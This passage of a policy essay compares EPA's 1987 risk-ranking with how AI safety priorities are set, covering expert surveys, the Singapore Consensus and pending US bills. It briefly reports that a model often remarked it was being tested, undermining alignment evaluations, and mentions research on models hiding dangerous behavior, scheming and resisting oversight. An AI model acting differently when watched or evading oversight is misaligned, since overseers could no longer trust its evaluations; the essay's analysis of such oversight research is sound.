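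The search matched particular words in titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper on fake news that never used a word like "misinformation" or "disinformation". A bigger limitation is that companies don't publish everything they do. They have the records of how people use their products, and they have legal and commercial reasons to keep any embarrassing findings private. Strauss and colleagues use this point to argue for outside access to the data, but it also makes a company's publications a poor guide to its total effort.

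### The ranked risks beside the effort

This table compares the experts' ranking with Hung and colleagues' counts of federal documents and Silva's counts of research papers. EPA's comparison also included the public's ranking, which the table omits because it is unknown for these eight risks.

| Risk | Expert rank by severity (of 24) | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with detailed measures | Conference papers, 2020–2025 |
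|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1st (tied) | 123 | 40 | 11 on tests for them |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1st (tied) | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 | 1 on biological risk; others unknown |
| Competitive dynamics | 1st (tied) | 251 | 41 | Unknown |
| Power centralization | 4th | 21 | 1 | Unknown |
| False information | 5th | 91 | 25 | 187 on misinformation and public debate |
| Misalignment | Unknown | 38 | 10 | 398 on alignment training, 113 on oversight |
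| Inequality and unemployment | Unknown | 36 | 7 | 58 on labor and data work |
| Discrimination | Unknown | 87 | 37 | 1,778 on fairness |

Power centralization is the clearest mismatch. The experts ranked it fourth of the 24 risks for severity, but it comes 21st by the number of federal documents that mention it. Only one document describes measures against it in any detail, and company frameworks don't cover it. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but 82 documents mention it. The mismatch is a reason to look at what existing law can do about concentrated power, but it doesn't prove that there are no protections, because antitrust law may already provide some without mentioning AI.

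Hundreds of papers deal with misalignment, but few federal documents do. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by late 2030 at about 17 percent without new measures and 9 percent with them. Part of the difference between research and law is reasonable, since training a model to behave well is a technical job. But lawmakers could require companies to test for misalignment or report signs of it, and a law that did so would have to mention it.

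The experts rated residual risk, so a low rank for a heavily covered risk would not show that effort was wasted. Federal documents, for example, mention security weaknesses in AI systems more than any other risk, but these weaknesses aren't among the experts' top five, perhaps because existing security work already reduces the risk.

EPA found in 1987 that its effort followed public concern. These figures don't show whether the same is true of AI. They would not support a strong claim even with comparable polls of public concern, because three of the eight risks in the table have no known severity rank and a count of documents or papers is a poor measure of how much work has been done.

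### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Silva argues that the AI safety field has used political and financial influence to draw attention away from harms that already affect the public, especially Black people. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms harder to see.

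The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on individuals. In online experiments, they showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others headlines about its immediate effects or its benefits. The headlines about survival made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones throughout. This is some evidence about public opinion, but not about any single risk in the table.

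The experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, but a company with 20 safety researchers can't assign all of them to both bioweapons and hiring discrimination. According to the review, the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

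*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment in AI, and this draws attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did bring in more investment, critics would still have to show that the investment took attention away from present harms. The paper also points out that companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands.

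Silva's own figures show that ethics research grew along with safety research. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all accepted papers, and overtook ethics in the final year. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year. The best evidence that safety crowded out ethics is that the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 percent at the machine learning and language conferences, where most safety papers appear. Even there, ethics may have lost share to other subjects, since more than 85 percent of the papers in 2025 were about neither safety nor ethics.

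The evidence about companies is more worrying. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate researchers' attention to bias declined as their work on alignment and testing increased. They blame commercial pressure and an ideology of existential risk. Their data can't separate the two, and commercial pressure alone could produce the same pattern, because alignment training also makes a product more useful to paying customers.

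Federal documents don't fit the claim well. Discrimination appears in 87 of them and misalignment in 38, and the documents on discrimination are also more likely to describe specific measures. Company frameworks fit it better, since most include thresholds for catastrophic harms but not for discrimination. But leaving discrimination out of a framework doesn't show that a company has taken effort away from it, since the company may deal with bias under a different policy.

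Safety work can also cause present harms directly, apart from crowding out. Silva cites papers showing that some methods for removing toxic language from models, and some filters for detecting it, work badly for speakers of African American English. A filter that flags a dialect as abuse may silence the people it was supposed to protect. These papers presented this as an ethics problem, and Silva found that only three of 254 race-focused papers described racial harm as a safety problem. If safety teams don't read the other papers, they may keep building filters with the same fault.

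To show that work on extreme risks had crowded out work on present harms, someone would need to find a company or funder that moved people or money from present harms to extreme risks, and explain why it did so. A count of papers can't show this because it covers only what researchers published, not what they would have worked on otherwise.

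## Could a ranking exercise change AI safety priorities?

A ranking could help a single funder decide where to spend new money on AI safety, but it is unlikely to redirect the whole field, because nobody controls all the money. Most state projects of the 1990s ranked risks but abandoned the second phase, comparing remedies and costs. AI safety researchers have started on that comparison with an expert survey and an international list of priorities, but both cover only technical research.

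### How the conditions compare

| Condition | EPA around 1987 | AI safety in 2026 | Acting on a ranking is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of money | One agency budget | Many funders, companies and governments | Harder for the field, easier for one funder |
| Existing programs | Large, with staff and outside supporters | Younger, many on temporary grants | Easier |
| Trend in funding | Tight for most of the 1980s | Growing | Easier |
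| Legal duties | Nine laws that limited transfers | Few binding duties | Easier for funders, harder with companies |
| Evidence | Some measurements of exposure and harm | Almost none on the worst outcomes | Harder |
| Pace of change | Mostly slow | Fast | Harder |
| Links between risks | Some overlap | Many risks cause or worsen others | Harder for risks, easier for remedies |

EPA had one budget but could move very little of it. A private foundation can double its spending on a risk without asking Congress, but it has to guess what other funders will do. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) lists three of the funders behind Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Suppose three funders read the same ranking and each give $10 million to the top item, which can use only $10 million well. Two-thirds of the money would do little good. To avoid this, funders would need a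 shared record of who pays for what, and the available data on effort are too limited to provide one.

A ranking is easier to use when funding is growing, because a funder only has to find the best next grant and can leave existing ones alone.

Few laws dictate which AI risks to work on, so AI has no equivalent of the 83 drinking-water contaminants that Congress ordered EPA to regulate. That leaves room for a ranking to change priorities, but it also leaves companies free to ignore one. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that the leading companies' commitments on transparency were "ultimately only voluntary". Some pressure now comes from the White House, whose AI task force has set a December 31 deadline for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*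 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Sometimes the obstacle to AI safety is getting companies to use existing methods rather than a lack of research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. EPA also depended on others to act. Morgenstern noted that states and private firms carried out most of its programs, so the agency had to guess how far they would fall short. But EPA could issue binding rules, whereas a foundation that pays for a better safety method can't make any company use it.

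The evidence is strong for some present harms. Bengio and colleagues cite a Unicef estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in one year. Estimates of the worst outcomes rest mostly on opinion. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities in their Delphi study as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

AI systems may also behave differently when they detect a test, a difficulty that EPA's analysts never faced with pollutants such as radon. When the research group Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test, and Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

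The evidence also goes out of date quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, models that anyone can download are three to 12 months behind the best closed models, so a dangerous capability that a few companies control today may be widely available next year. By contrast, the Science Advisory Board found in 1990 that most of the problems that had looked serious in 1987 still did.

Because AI risks are linked, it is hard to say how much harm each one causes, but the links matter less when ranking remedies. A better way to monitor AI agents, for example, might reduce fraud, cyberattacks and loss of control.

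### A survey that scored 105 areas of research

*Expert Survey* comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, and invited 515 researchers to score the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

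- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25. The tractability question improves on EPA's 1987 project and the Delphi study because it addresses what additional money would achieve.

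The table shows the five highest scores, followed by two areas that scored high on importance but much lower on tractability.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
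| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Secure supply chains for AI systems | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The experts preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. They considered access control as important as tests for deception but doubted that $10 million would achieve much on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programs lasting two to five years for such areas. A ranking of risks alone could not have shown which work suits a small grant and which needs a government budget.

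The exact order of the areas means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because too few people had rated them. Their list of the 15 most promising areas was supposed to include only those scoring at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50.

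The choice of experts is a bigger concern. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, then encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. Many were presumably judging the value of their own work. All but one of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues consider a strong signal for funders, but the signal is weak if people tend to think well of their own field.

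Multiplying the scores can also put the wrong area first, because agreement with a statement doesn't measure how much harm the work would prevent. Suppose solving problem A would prevent 10,000 deaths and solving problem B would prevent 1,000. An expert could strongly agree that both are important and give each a 5. Suppose also that $10 million would get 1 percent of the way to solving A or 5 percent of the way to solving B. The money would prevent 100 deaths if spent on A and 50 if spent on B. But B would show more measurable progress, so the expert might give it a 5 for tractability and A only a 3. B would then rank above A, 25 to 15, even though spending the money on A would prevent twice as many deaths.

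The two questions also gave respondents no way to rate work as potentially harmful. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top area, could help developers build more capable systems.

All the funding that O'Brien and colleagues describe came before the survey, so none of it can be a response to the survey. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had already given $25 million for tests of AI agents. It had also invited proposals in 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behavior, and planned to spend $40 million on them. Funders and experts evidently agreed on much before anyone published a ranking. A later grant for dangerous-capability tests would therefore not prove that the survey had influenced anyone.

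### Priorities without an order

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had many more contributors, over 100 people from 11 countries, but produced no ranking. Singapore convened a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several government safety institutes.

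The 2026 edition groups research into assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them after release, and helping society withstand failures. The last group has its own heading for the first time because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them. The document names three particularly urgent subjects: misuse, the safety of downloadable models, and systems that resist oversight. It also lists priorities in seven policy areas. Those for biological and chemical weapons include measuring how much a model helps a would-be attacker, filtering dangerous material out of training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

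Bengio and colleagues don't score these priorities, and they acknowledge that the contributors disagree about how to prioritize them. With dozens of unranked priorities, a funder could justify almost any grant. But the document does include some useful information on tractability. For sexual abuse images of children, Bengio and colleagues write that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. A funder should therefore probably spend the next dollar on adoption rather than on another detection method.

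It would be hard to tell whether the Consensus has changed what laboratories do, because the 2025 edition drew on earlier priority lists, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. If these organizations now work on the Consensus's priorities, they may be following plans they already had.

Power centralization is the clearest gap between risk and effort, but neither exercise could draw attention to it. The most promising remedies are probably legal and political, and the Consensus excludes policy research while O'Brien and colleagues left out governance. The Science Advisory Board had similarly complained about omissions from EPA's 1987 list.

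### Is it worth doing?

The best argument for ranking is that it can reveal neglected risks, as the Delphi study has already helped to do for power centralization. Comparison is also a harder test for applicants than an ordinary grant application, because researchers can usually show that a project is useful but have more difficulty showing that it is more useful than a project in another field. O'Brien and colleagues fear that without such comparisons, money will go to the most visible laboratories and the most popular lines of research.

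A ranking can also leave a public record of reasons, which makes mistakes easier to find than when a committee only announces its decisions. Readers can find the weak points in EPA's estimate for waste sites because EPA published its calculations, and in the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe because the Delphi team published the experts' comments.

*False precision* is the easiest objection to deal with. The organizers can group risks into broad bands, publish the range of answers and test whether one changed vote would alter the result. This won't stop journalists from quoting the top item, but it lets funders see how uncertain the ranking is.

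*Capture* is harder to prevent, because whoever draws up the list decides what can be ranked. O'Brien and colleagues chose the 105 areas with advice from about 15 experts, and respondents later suggested 16 more. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

AI companies have a larger stake in the outcome, and they already try to shape the rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft law Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers was much weaker than a bill already before Congress. Excluding companies altogether would be a mistake, since they know the most about their own unreleased models. They could supply evidence without voting, and the organizers could publish any company proposals that the exercise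 rejected.

There is a real danger that funders will use a ranking to justify cuts. In the survey, theoretical research on machine learning ranked near the bottom, and a funder looking for savings could cite that result. But the experts were judging what an extra $10 million would do, not what the field would lose if existing work stopped. The organizers can explain this distinction on the first page, though they can't control how others use the list.

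Some rankings go out of date faster than others. O'Brien and colleagues began consulting experts in October 2024 and published in May 2025. By then, new "reasoning" models had raised problems that the published list did not cover. A ranking of remedies may last longer than a ranking of current dangers. Three of the four groups in the 2026 Singapore Consensus were already in the 2025 edition, even though AI had changed greatly since then. Annual updates would probably be enough for most items, with earlier revisions after a major incident.

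These replies don't make a ranking accurate, but a funder has to choose between proposals anyway. A ranking should be compared with the funder's current way of choosing, which may be no more accurate and is often less open.

### The bills in Congress

A federal regulator could eventually use a ranking too. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on the most advanced AI as of December 4, 2026, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

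| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced in the Senate |
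| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a bipartisan July bill |

Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which aimed to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined the revised bill. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for comments on their outline in November. Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

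None of these is likely to become law soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

If one does pass, the new regulator will have to decide which dangers to test for first. A ranking can help with this, as it did when EPA's air office scheduled its standards for toxic air pollution. The office could act on the ranking because it controlled the whole schedule. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, but the regulator could use the time to compare possible tests.

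Congress could require such a comparison, as Senator Moynihan proposed for EPA in the 1990s. But it should let the regulator decide which dangers to list, because a list written into law would be hard to update as the technology changed.

### A workable design

One large funder with a growing budget should probably run the first exercise, because it could act on the result at once without cutting anyone's funding. A government institute that tests models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could prepare the evidence, but it has no authority over other organizations' budgets.

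Jones found that the usefulness of a state project depended more on who took part than on how technically sound its ranking was. If decision-makers did not help design the process, they might not use the results. The people who approve the funder's grants should therefore help design the exercise and sit on the panel. The other members could include specialists from several fields, forecasters with a good record and some people from outside AI, because specialists and forecasters have disagreed widely about the risks.

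The panel would rank proposals for work, not risks, in five steps:

1. *Make the list.* Staff start with the Singapore priorities, add legal and policy measures, and invite suggestions from anyone. They narrow these to about 12 proposals of equal size, such as $10 million over two years, and publish the ones they leave out. The Carnegie Mellon method for ranking risks has worked with lists of about this length.
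2. *Write the evidence.* For each proposal, a few pages explain which harm it would reduce, what the money would change, who already funds similar work, who would have to adopt the results, and whether it could make another risk worse.
3. *Score everything.* Every member scores every proposal, alone at first and again after discussion. They estimate a range for how much harm the work would prevent, with separate estimates for deaths, economic losses and damage to rights or democracy.
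4. *Publish bands.* The panel sorts the proposals into high, medium and low, and gives its reasons and disagreements.
5. *Spend the money.* The funder commits a fixed amount before the exercise starts, and explains in public if it departs from the ranking.

Requiring every member to score every proposal avoids a weakness of the survey and the Delphi study, in which different people rated different items. Equal-sized proposals bring the scores closer to measuring marginal risk reduction, but they would put work that needs $100 million at a disadvantage, so a government or a group of funders would need a separate list for large projects.

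The funder should repeat the exercise every year before it sets its grant budget. Between rounds, staff would revise the evidence on a proposal if a new model or a serious incident made that evidence wrong. For the first few years, the ranking should guide only new money, so that nobody could use it to justify a cut the panel had not studied.

The exercise must also be worth its cost. If it costs $1 million and guides $20 million in grants, it must make those grants over 5 percent more effective. Otherwise, the funder would do better to spend the $1 million on another grant.

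The funder can easily test whether the ranking changes its spending. Before the panel meets, its staff write down how they would spend the money and seal the answer. If the final grants match that plan, the ranking made no difference. If they don't, the published reasons should explain why. Later, the funder can check whether each project achieved what the panel expected and whether any developer adopted the results. The state projects kept no such record, which is one reason people still disagree about how much Washington's clean air law owed to its ranking.
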